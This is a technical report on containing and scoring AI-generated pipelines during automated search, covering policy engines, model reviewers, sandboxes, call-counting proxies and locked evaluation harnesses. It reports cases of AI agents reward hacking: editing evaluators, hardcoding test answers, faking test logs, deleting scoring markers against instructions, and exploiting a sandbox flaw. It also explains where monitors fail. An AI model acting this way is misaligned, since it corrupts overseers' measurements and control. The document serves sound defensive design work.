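A model can also usefully draft the rules for a person to correct. In one of the AgentSpec experiments, OpenAI's o1 wrote safety rules for agents that control robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules flagged only 71% of the dangerous actions. Letting the optimizer put rules into force would let it change its own limits, which limit 6 forbids.

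### Tests on pipelines that a model wrote

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that people built. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code-running agents, robot agents and self-driving cars. Shi and colleagues tested Progent mostly on single agents, and on one hand-built team of a coordinator and six specialists. Kamath and colleagues tested single agents.

The main exception is SEVerA, in which Banerjee and colleagues had an optimizer write whole customer-service programs around a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every tool call in these programs had to pass Agent-C's checker. For comparison, they ran the same search without the policy:

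| | Violations without the policy | Violations with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 10.3% | 0% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Airline | 25.5% | 0% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

Optimizing only for completed tasks produced programs that broke the airline's policy in about a quarter of conversations. The check removed the violations, and the completion rate was higher with it. The check may not have caused that increase, though, because the optimizer in the comparison search had never seen the policy. Telling that optimizer the rules without enforcing them might have produced some of the same gain.

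It makes sense that the check carried over, because an engine that examines each tool call works the same way whoever wrote the program, provided the program can't reach the tools any other way. Progent doesn't meet that condition in one of its two modes, where it runs as a proxy between the agent and outside servers and can't check calls to tools built into the agent. None of these experiments tested referral to a person during a pipeline search, so it isn't known how many referrals there would be or how good the decisions would be.

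### A second model as reviewer

A rule engine can't judge a prompt. The earlier candidate with six fixed model calls formally met limit 5, but its prompts told the model to set its own subgoals. No rule about tools or arguments would catch that, but another language model could read the prompts and flag the problem. Such a reviewer can also look for reward hacking, which may not involve any forbidden resource.

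When a policy can be written as a formal rule, however, a model is a poor substitute. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a model that reads a policy in plain language and judges an agent's outputs against it. Across several open-weight models, agents followed the rules 38% of the time with no protection, 74% with DynaGuard and 100% with Agent-C. In one conversation under DynaGuard, the agent revealed the details of a customer's order without first checking who was asking.

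*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested model reviewers on a task that is hard to reduce to rules. The team gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the test files. The team hid up to ten of each problem's tests from the agents and had several models judge the finished programs.

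On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5's only error was to flag an honest program. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, every judge missed at least two cases, although people could reasonably disagree about many of those cases.

The hidden tests added little. Three programs by Claude Code passed all of them with shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, while a few legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or overlooked an unusual input. Some agents copied in only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so a comparison of visible and hidden scores would have classed their programs as legitimate attempts that failed. However, hidden tests are usually cheaper to run than a model reviewer, and persuasive text inside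 a program can't affect their results.

These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. The test included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so they could have missed cheating that no method flagged. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges do worse on larger codebases. A pipeline of several hundred lines with a dozen prompts is closer to a larger codebase than to these programs. The judges were also looking for cheating on tests, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would detect a candidate that saves text between questions.

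### Review after scoring

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, put a model reviewer inside a search loop. Their system, Vesper, tries to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A coding agent writes each candidate, the evaluation harness scores it, and then a cheaper model reads the code to judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper never builds new candidates from flagged ones.

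The team ran each condition twice, always with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some conditions, the agent could also query a database of past trials:

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Flagged | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
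| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The reviewer flagged candidates only from the stronger model, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models exploit scorers more often. The percentages count flags rather than confirmed cheating, and the paper gives no error rate for the reviewer. It also doesn't explain why the share of flagged candidates doubled with the database. With two runs per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

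Without review, the stronger model's top raw score exceeded 10¹⁰. That score must be false, because 26 circles that don't overlap inside the square have a total area of at most 1, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The team left out every score above 3 when reporting results from the runs without review.

This crude filter did as well as the reviewer. Review did not raise the best valid score in any of the four comparisons, and in three the score was lower with review. The table in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper lists the same best score for the stronger model with and without review, although they write that review helped it. Review also uses up tokens that could go toward generating candidates. Without the database, the stronger model produced 338 candidates per run with review and 452 without. The weaker model's counts were much closer, at 101 and 110, so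 its lower scores may be mostly chance.

Reviewers may still be useful to the company despite the experiment's result. Circle packing has a known limit on scores, so the worst cheating is easy to spot. The company's task has no such limit, and a candidate that answers 95% of questions correctly may be cheating or may just be good. If the score is false, the search could keep building on that candidate for many rounds. Removing the candidate before the next selection prevents this.

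Removing a candidate from the population can't undo what it did while the evaluation harness was scoring it. If a candidate sends each question and the retrieved documents to an outside server, it will have sent all 200 questions by the time the reviewer reads the code. It may also have spent the budget, deleted files or altered the scorer. If it altered the scorer, the scores of later candidates are also wrong.

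Reviewing a program before it runs avoids this if the reviewer catches the problem. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training models for machine-learning engineering. Some of the models learned to shuffle the rows of a sample answer file and submit it as a solution. The team had o3-mini inspect each program before running it. If o3-mini detected cheating, the program never ran and received a reward of −0.5.

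*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in the same position to review an optimizer's changes to a pipeline. The reviewer rejects a change that copies training questions and answers into the pipeline or adds more than five worked examples to a file. The optimizer receives the reason and may revise the change up to three times. On questions about telecom networks, the final pipeline reached 86.9% accuracy with this review and 80.1% without it. Unlike in Vesper, the comparison used separate test questions, on which memorized answers help little.

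An early review has less evidence to work with, because there are no execution traces yet. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes a model that reviews the whole experiment before the search begins. It was good at finding common loopholes in the scoring, but new ones still often emerged during the search. In one case, a candidate defined its own list type and redefined "length" for it.

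The company can review candidates both before the run and after scoring, since the two reviews serve different purposes. In the first, the policy engine determines what the candidate may use, and a model can read the prompts for problems the rules don't cover. In the second, a model can compare the code with the traces and remove candidates whose scores came from cheating. If the rules and the first model reviewer both miss a harmful action, it will still happen during the run unless the environment blocks it.

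## Sandboxed evaluation

A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can access and how many resources it can use. Candidate 31's sandbox, for example, would contain the manuals and the returns policy but no other company documents.

### What a sandbox restricts

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. The system had only minimal sandboxing. In one run, the generated code kept launching new copies of itself until a person had to stop the processes. In another, the code saved a checkpoint at every update step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

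*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, includes a later account from the system's developers. In the time-limit case, the model raised the limit from two hours to four after an experiment reached it. The developers now describe the environment as a "controlled sandbox", which fits poorly with the 2024 description.

The popular description of this case as an AI breaking out of its constraints is probably overstated. The model seems to have changed the experiment file, which it was supposed to edit, and people who examined the released code found no instruction to leave the time limit alone. A limit inside code that the model may rewrite is not enforced. A separate program that shuts down the whole environment after two hours would enforce the limit even if the model changed the number in the experiment file.

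Limits on processes and storage would also have contained the other two incidents. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, still reports minimal direct sandboxing. It strongly recommends containers, restricted internet access, and limits on storage and processes.

Other research systems have such limits. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment with 8 gigabytes of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes, switches off the network before the experiment starts, and deletes the environment afterwards. *CodeScientist* (2025) also limits spending, allowing $1 of model use and 90 minutes of running time per round of debugging, with overall limits of $10 and six hours.

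*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, rose from 20% to 50%. Every version ran in an isolated sandbox, with a strict time limit on each execution. Sakana AI, one of the organisations involved, says in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that people supervised the runs and web access was strictly limited. An archive recorded every change and the version it came from. This helped the team find versions that had tampered with markers used in scoring, although such a record can't block a bad change.

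### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

Common sandboxes differ mainly in how they separate a candidate from the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A program opens files, starts other processes and uses the network through the kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can give the program access to everything on the host.

A restricted process is an ordinary program whose requests to the kernel pass through a filter. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that restricts processes in this way. Fixed rules determine which folders the process may read or write. A supervisor program outside the process handles decisions that depend on the details of a request, such as the web address to be contacted.

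A container gives a program its own view of the file system, network and running processes, but shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability can let code escape. The gVisor system reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the host, but this slows down programs that make many kernel requests. A small virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this inner kernel still has to break through the virtual-machine software to reach the host.

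Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| Kind of sandbox | What handles the candidate's requests | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | The host's kernel, behind a filter | 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The host's kernel, behind a default filter | 300 ms |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | 100 ms |

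Start-up time matters most for agents that run many very short commands. The company's search might test 60 candidates on 200 questions each, which takes 12,000 sandboxes if every question gets a new one. Starting them one after another would take an hour with Docker, 20 minutes with Firecracker and just over a minute with Sandlock. But if each question also needs five seconds of model calls, those calls add almost 17 hours, so faster start-up is not a strong reason to choose weaker isolation.

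Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their tool assumes the kernel has no exploitable flaws. The tool limits memory by adding up what the process requests, which they consider sufficient for buggy code. They say Linux's built-in resource groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

No sandbox is certain to hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained to work for very long periods, that found and used a flaw in its sandbox.

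Some isolation exists only to keep programs from interfering with each other. Vesper, the circle-packing system, runs up to four coding agents at once and gives each its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files, so that two agents don't overwrite the same file. Ishibashi and colleagues estimate that running four agents in parallel made the searches 3.2 to 3.9 times faster and cut the longest from about 70 hours to 20.

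A worktree is an ordinary folder, so it doesn't provide the "complete filesystem isolation" they describe. An agent can still open files in neighboring folders, and all the worktrees share the repository's internal data. Separate copies keep the company's candidates from colliding, but to stop one candidate from reading another's saved answers, the company also needs a sandbox that hides the other folders.

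### Enforcing limits 2, 3 and 4

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a design that suits the company well. Each agent job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card. The machine can communicate only through a few channels to programs on the host, which decide what may pass. The company could use one such machine per question:

1. A program called the runner starts a new virtual machine. The candidate's code and the permitted documents are on read-only disks.
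2. The runner sets this question's call counter to zero and passes in the question.
3. The candidate sends each model request to a proxy, a program outside the machine that checks the request, counts it and forwards it to the model service.
4. The candidate returns its answer, and the runner destroys the machine.

The proxy applies these rules to every request:

```
if the model is not approved:          refuse
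if any option is not approved:         refuse
if this question's count is already 8: refuse
add 1 to the count
add the company's key and forward the request
```

For candidate 31, the company would replace the 8 with a 7, because its permissions allow only seven calls. The proxy has to check and raise the count in a single step. Otherwise, a candidate with one call left could send two requests at the same moment, and both might pass the check before the proxy raised the count. Retries by the proxy must count too.

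The first rule enforces limit 1. The second stops a candidate from setting an option that lets the model search the web. The candidate never holds the key to the model service, so it can't make model calls by another route. Ghosh uses a similar arrangement in which the virtual machine contains only a placeholder key, which the host replaces with the real one in requests to the right service.

The call counter must run outside the candidate's process, because code in a Python process can usually reach everything else in it. A candidate could reset the count or replace the counting function. Dharna and colleagues include an example from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. One program found the correct answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. A call counter in the same memory would be just as exposed. It could also fail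 by accident, for instance if the candidate restarts after a crash and the count begins again at zero.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies the same principle to a research agent that can revise its own prompts and tools. Code that the agent can't change records its tool calls, without relying on the agent's report, and checks spending before every model call, with a default cap of $4 per run. The price of a call is known only afterwards, so the last call can push the total slightly over the cap. A limit on the number of calls avoids this problem because each call adds exactly one. To enforce a strict spending limit, the proxy could set aside the highest possible price of a request before forwarding it.

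Limit 3 is easiest to enforce without a network. AutoResearchClaw blocks connections with firewall rules inside the container, which works only as long as the experiment can't change those rules. A machine with no network card doesn't depend on firewall rules. It also can't look up internet addresses, so code can't send data out by hiding it in the look-ups.

Data can still leave the sandbox through the model proxy, because a candidate can put anything it has read into a prompt to the model service. Ghosh describes a similar limitation in his system, which restricts the hosts an agent may contact but doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to them. If complaint files must not reach the model service, the company has to keep them out of the sandbox.

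For limit 4, the runner destroys the whole machine after each question, because a program that keeps running can store text in its variables even if its temporary files are deleted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* likewise recommends a separate sandbox for each session, since a reused one can carry material from one user to the next. The proxy must also refuse any option that makes the model service save files or conversations for later use.

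The draft-and-settle classifier still runs when storage is wiped, but it starts every question with no memory of past examples. It therefore loses the advantage that would have led the search to select it.

### What a monitor can enforce

The call counter works well because it can detect a violation just before it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced this way. It considers a monitor that follows a program step by step and stops it if the next step would break a rule. The monitor's decision can depend on what has happened so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with a different input.

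Write P(σ) if a run σ obeys the rule. A monitor of this kind can enforce the rule only if three conditions hold:

- **Each run counts separately.** A program obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for every one of its runs.
- **Nothing later repairs a violation.** If P fails for a partial run τ, it also fails for every continuation of τ.
- **Every violation shows by some finite point.** If P fails for σ, it already fails for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

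Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. They require that some definite bad thing never happens.

Limit 2 is a safety property because a violation, the ninth model call, is visible in a single run and no later step can undo it. The monitor needs only nine states, one for each number of calls made so far, from zero to eight. Each call moves it to the next state, and in the last state it blocks any further call.

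Limit 4 isn't a safety property if it literally means that nothing about one customer's question may affect the answer to the next. Suppose the pipeline handles a refund complaint and then tells another customer that delivery takes three to five days. To check whether the complaint affected that answer, we would need to know what the pipeline would have said after a different first question. The monitor records only the run that took place, so the first condition fails.

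The sandbox therefore enforces a stricter rule, that nothing the candidate writes is kept after the question ends. This rule is a safety property and prevents the influence that limit 4 forbids, provided the proxy and the model service keep nothing either. Schneider observes that monitors meant to control information flow always enforce a stricter substitute of this kind. The stricter rule also blocks harmless behaviour. For example, a candidate can't keep an index of the manuals between questions, even though the index contains nothing about customers. The company can avoid this problem by building the index itself and putting it on the read-only disk.

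Limit 5, which forbids model output from deciding which step runs next, raises the same difficulty. A monitor may record a model reply followed by a second search, but it can't determine whether the search would also have happened after a different reply. A type checker can rule out that dependence, so the sandbox can't replace checking the code first for limit 5.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. The rule "every customer gets a reply within 30 seconds" is broken at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent this by stopping the candidate, because that doesn't produce a reply. The company can instead enforce a 30-second limit on the candidate's running time and have its own code send a fixed message when time runs out.

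### From the trial to live use

A sandbox limits what a candidate can do during the trial, but it doesn't show how the winning candidate will behave on other questions or with wider permissions.

A candidate might try to look up parcels on a courier's website and answer from the company's documents if the connection fails. In the sandbox, every look-up fails, so the candidate is scored only on answers from the documents. If the company then installs it on a server with internet access, it will send a customer's details to the courier the first time someone asks about a late parcel. The optimizer needn't have planned this, since programmers routinely write code that handles a failed connection.

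A candidate that tries to connect outside the sandbox can score as well as one that never tries, so selection alone may not remove it. The company should therefore log every blocked attempt and inspect or reject the candidates responsible. The log will still miss an attempt that only an unusual question would trigger.

Selection can also make behaviour differ between test and use, without any reasoning. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researchers tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying there.

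That result depended on a reward for fast copying outside the test. The company's search has no such reward as long as candidates run only in the sandbox. It would have one if the company deployed several candidates, measured how well they did with real customers, and let the optimizer build on those that did best.

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to keep the same restrictions in live use. Limits 2, 3 and 4 then hold for every question, including kinds that the search set never contained. For example, the earlier candidate makes one call for questions in English and twelve for questions in Portuguese. The proxy blocks its ninth call even if no one tested it in Portuguese. But the restrictions don't guarantee that the candidate still works well when it reaches a limit. Customers who write in Portuguese may now get an error message, and a trial in English would not reveal this.

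Keeping the restrictions costs fairly little computing time. At 300 milliseconds each, starting a sandbox for 50,000 questions a month takes about four hours of machine time in total, and the company can start machines in advance so that customers don't wait. Other costs are more awkward:

- **Outages.** If the proxy fails, the pipeline can't call a model. Letting calls through uncounted would keep the service running but give up limit 2. Ghosh's system makes the stricter choice and stops when it can't record what it must.
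- **Follow-up questions.** A customer who asks "and how long does that take?" needs the pipeline to know what came before. The company's website can store the conversation and send all of it with each question, so that the pipeline itself still keeps nothing.
- **New features.** The company may later want the pipeline to contact the courier after all. The old trial says almost nothing about how the candidate will use that permission.

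For the courier feature, the company could repeat the trial with a mock version of the courier's website inside the sandbox. The mock site would return invented parcel data and record every query. A person could then check, before any real customer's details leave the company, whether the candidate sends only parcel numbers or whole complaints.

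## Fixed evaluation harnesses

A sandbox blocks a candidate from reaching the network and other customers' questions, but the search still selects a candidate by its score. If the optimizer can change how the company computes that score, the search can select a candidate that answers no questions. Limit 6 therefore prohibits anything in the search from changing the scorer, the limits or the optimizer.

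The usual way to enforce this is a fixed evaluation harness. The company keeps the code and data used to run and score candidates where neither the optimizer nor any candidate can edit them. Some of that material must also be unreadable to them.

### What must stay out of reach

The scoring code needs protection, and so does everything else that determines the result:

| What to protect | What the optimizer could do with access | Where the company keeps it |
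|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Mark every reply correct | On a separate scoring machine |
| Expected answers | Copy them into a candidate | On the scoring machine only |
| Clock and call counts | Report less time or fewer calls | In the runner and the model proxy |
| Logs | Record tests that never ran | In files that only the runner can write |
| Selection rule | Promote a candidate with a low score | In a program that only the company can edit |

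A candidate must never have access to the expected answer to the question it is working on. The optimizer, however, often learns the search-set answers because the scores and traces reveal which replies the grader accepted. It could then write those answers into a candidate's code. A locked scorer can't prevent this, so the company also needs held-out questions that the optimizer has no information about.

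*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a search that selects candidates using tasks hidden from the optimizer. The optimizer writes code for an agent that does tasks on a desktop computer. The optimizer can read the instructions, traces and scores for 30 training tasks, but not the checks behind those scores, and it sees nothing from the 16 validation tasks. Each new candidate runs on all 46 tasks, each in a fresh virtual machine. The validation scores go only to the program that chooses which candidates to build on, drops the weakest and picks the winner.

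Selection can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose the company's 60 candidates would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a sample of 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 3 points either way, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) is about 0.032. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 60 scores will be around 77%. The search in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* reduces this effect by rerunning the three leading candidates every five steps and averaging their results.

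Test environments can contain answers that nobody noticed were there. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the score of the company's own coding model suddenly jumped on one benchmark but not on others. The test environments still contained the projects' full version history, and the model had searched it for the reference solutions. Removing the history was easy, but a review of sample runs then found other tricks, some of which no fix to the benchmark could prevent.

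The company could make the same mistake. If its test questions come from old customer emails and the document store contains the staff's replies to them, a candidate can retrieve the expected answer with an ordinary search. It would score well in the trial and do worse on new questions, which have no stored reply.

### Scoring one reply

With these protections in place, the company can score a reply as follows:

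1. The candidate answers one question in its sandbox. The runner records the time, and the proxy supplies the number of model calls.
2. A format check confirms that there is exactly one reply, in plain text, of at most 2,000 characters. Anything else counts as a failure.
3. The scoring machine loads a clean copy of the grader and compares the reply with the expected answer.
4. The scoring machine saves the result. The optimizer receives a copy, and the selection program reads the original.

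The format check comes before the grader because a grader can behave unpredictably on input its author didn't expect. CacheCraft's harness, for example, never checked the length of a list. In the AlphaEvolve case, a candidate returned its own type of list with a false length. Sending replies between machines as plain text prevents the second problem, because the scoring machine builds its own copy of the text and measures it with its own code.

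The clock has to run outside the sandbox for the same reason as the call counter.

### Testing the defences separately

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what happens when a harness has only some of these protections. Their agents tried to raise a test score by editing programs that train small machine-learning models. The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each run began with a new workspace containing the training script, the evaluation script and the data.

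An agent could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by reading the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen compared four settings, which they call trust regimes. First they ran a scripted attacker that tried both kinds of cheating every time:

| Setting | Edits to the scorer that succeeded | Reads of test data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
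| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers 120 runs with each of two models, and the results were identical for both. Using only one protection left the other route completely open. The zeros confirm that the protections worked as designed, but they give little information about other attacks because the runs repeated the same scripted ones.

An agent edited the evaluation script in its workspace despite the locked scorer. The system detected the edit by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the original's. It then ran a clean copy of the script from outside the workspace, so the edit didn't affect the score.

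The block on test data was weaker. It intercepted file reads inside the training process and refused those that involved test files. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that it could miss reads by other programs that the training script started. The company's design avoids this gap by leaving the expected answers out of the sandbox.

In a second experiment, two kinds of agent received an ordinary prompt to improve the score, with no suggestion of cheating. They edited the evaluator in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scorer reduced the share of runs that ended with a compromised score from half to zero.

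The 50% figure combines the two kinds of agent, which Atinafu and Cohen call "naive" and "instruction". Each kind contributed half of the 240 runs per setting and model, and the paper gives no breakdown, so one kind might have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. An "attempt" also includes any edit to the evaluation script, even a harmless one, although the reported scores in the unlocked settings did tend to exceed the true ones.

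The models were also small and old: TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion). A stronger model might edit the evaluator less often because it understands the task better, or more often because it notices the opportunity. So although the experiment is good evidence that the two defences cover different attacks, it doesn't reliably indicate how often a current optimizer would cheat.

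The protections also made runs longer. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both protections added about 2% to the median running time. In the unscripted runs, locking the scorer added 25–31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra rounds of evaluation and extra checks. At that rate, the company's search, which used 17 hours of model calls, would take four or five hours longer.

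In the control runs with no protection, the reported score differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, although no agent had edited anything. To avoid such false alarms, Atinafu and Cohen labelled a mismatch inconclusive unless the file records also contained evidence of cheating.

### Evidence that the candidate can alter

Even an untampered scorer can give a false result if it relies on evidence that the candidate produces. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Sakana AI reports that the agent sometimes pretended to use tools. In one case, it wrote a log showing that unit tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

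The team tried to use the system to correct this fault. They wrote a scoring function that detected false claims of tool use and asked the agent to improve its score. The function relied on markers that the team had added to record tool use. Many of the new versions addressed the problem, but in some cases the agent removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The function could then no longer detect false claims, and one such version got a perfect score.

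Locking the scoring function would not have helped, because the agent didn't need to edit it. The team could have recorded tool calls outside the agent's code, as Ganesan's research agent does, and checked the agent's claims against that record.

As a simpler case, suppose the company wants candidates to consult the returns policy before they answer questions about refunds, and the grader looks for the line "Source: returns policy". A candidate can add that line to every reply without opening the document. The document store's access log is better evidence, provided the candidate can't write to it.

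The scorer should also treat missing evidence as a failure. The marker trick worked because the scorer treated output without markers as free of faults. Similarly, the prompt optimizer that Wahi described benefited from output that the evaluation code couldn't parse, because the code gave such output a respectable rating by default.

Some checks inside the editable code are still useful. The appendix to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) contains a check that the agent wrote for itself. It rejects a proposed repair that is empty or changes only test files, and it allows up to three attempts. The check can improve the agent's answers, but the harness can't depend on it because a later version of the agent may delete it.

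### Whether the optimizer should stay fixed

Limit 6 covers the optimizer as well as the scorer, and fixing the optimizer may have a drawback. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a fixed optimizer restricts how far a system can improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which some of the same researchers built, uses a handwritten procedure to decide what the agent should change next. That procedure suits coding tasks but works badly elsewhere. Adding a second optimizer to improve the first would leave the same problem, because the second would be fixed.

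Their answer is to put the agent that does the tasks and the agent that rewrites it into one program, all of which the system can edit. They tested this on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The scores are medians over five runs, on tasks that the system had not seen:

| System | Optimizer | Paper review | Robot rewards |
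|---|---|---|---|
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed, designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by people | Fixed, adapted to each kind of task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without self-editing | Fixed, general | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | Editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable optimizer did much better than the two fixed ones that nobody had adapted to the tasks. Its lead over the one people had adapted was not statistically significant. The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent failed only by formatting its answers incorrectly.

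A transfer experiment provides stronger support. Zhang and colleagues took optimizers that had rewritten themselves on these tasks and used them to build agents that grade solutions to math olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the original optimizer. The rewritten optimizers had acquired general tools, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

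In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues didn't let the system change the tasks, the evaluation procedure, the underlying language models or the rule for choosing which agents to build on. The system ran in containers with limits on time and memory, and it had no access to the final test tasks. The researchers say that fixing the selection and evaluation procedures improves stability and safety, but prevents the system from modifying itself fully.

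In another experiment, the system could edit its selection rule. It started with random selection and soon wrote rules that balanced good scores against unexplored options. The average score on the two kinds of task was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with a human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment provides no reason to let the system edit the selection rule.

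The company could therefore split limit 6 and let the optimizer rewrite its own prompts, memory and search methods, while keeping the scorer, the limits and the selection rule fixed. This is safe only if something outside the optimizer enforces the limits, as the proxy does for limit 2.

A change to the scorer can cause trouble even when it is an improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. One task had a faulty scoring script that failed every test case if a single case failed. The best agent from the search included a small patch that prevented one failed case from failing the rest.

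The researchers note with interest that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. For the company, though, the patch would break limit 6. A candidate with the patch is scored more leniently than its predecessors were, so their scores are no longer strictly comparable. The patch can't explain the agent's whole improvement, because the agent also did better on four outside benchmarks. The optimizer should be able to report such a fault, but a person should make the repair and rescore the earlier candidates.

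### Gaming a scorer that nobody has changed

NIST, the US standards institute, advises that scoring functions should measure what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. Locking the scorer prevents one kind of gaming, but it doesn't make the scorer measure the right thing.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Weco AI, 2026) measures how often this matters. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps improving a piece of code. They could see one score but not a second, more realistic test.

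The first set of tasks came from KernelBench, which concerns small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden test measured how fast a complete model trained with the program in it. The second set was ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, where the agents saw results for only some of the test cases.

A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. An agent might turn off calculations that training needs but the speed test doesn't, or write code that works only for the input sizes in the test. In both cases, the scorer would measure the higher speed accurately.

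This definition also includes honest work, since a program can run faster on its own but make no difference to a model that spends little time running it. The percentages therefore measure how often the visible score was misleading, and the share of deliberate tricks is probably much lower.

Longer searches made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. (The abstract presents these figures as the overall rate of reward hacking, but the results section attributes them to KernelBench.) A likely reason is that the optimizer finds most of the real improvements early, and later steps select whatever else raises the visible score.

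The researchers also tried having the agent review its own search for signs of gaming. They varied how often this happened and measured the share of runs that counted as reward hacking:

| When the agent reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
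| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of the variation may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The company couldn't rely on this method to correct a poor scorer.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, gave agents 30 tasks that required much larger programs, such as a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the written specification.

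In one search, the task was to write a compiler. An early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate contained a table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later candidate because it had the higher visible score.

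Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The company might see something similar if each test question covers a single topic. A candidate could answer separate questions about refunds and deliveries well, then fail when a customer asks for a refund because a delivery was late.

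When the visible tests also included ones that combined features, the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but lacks a reason to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

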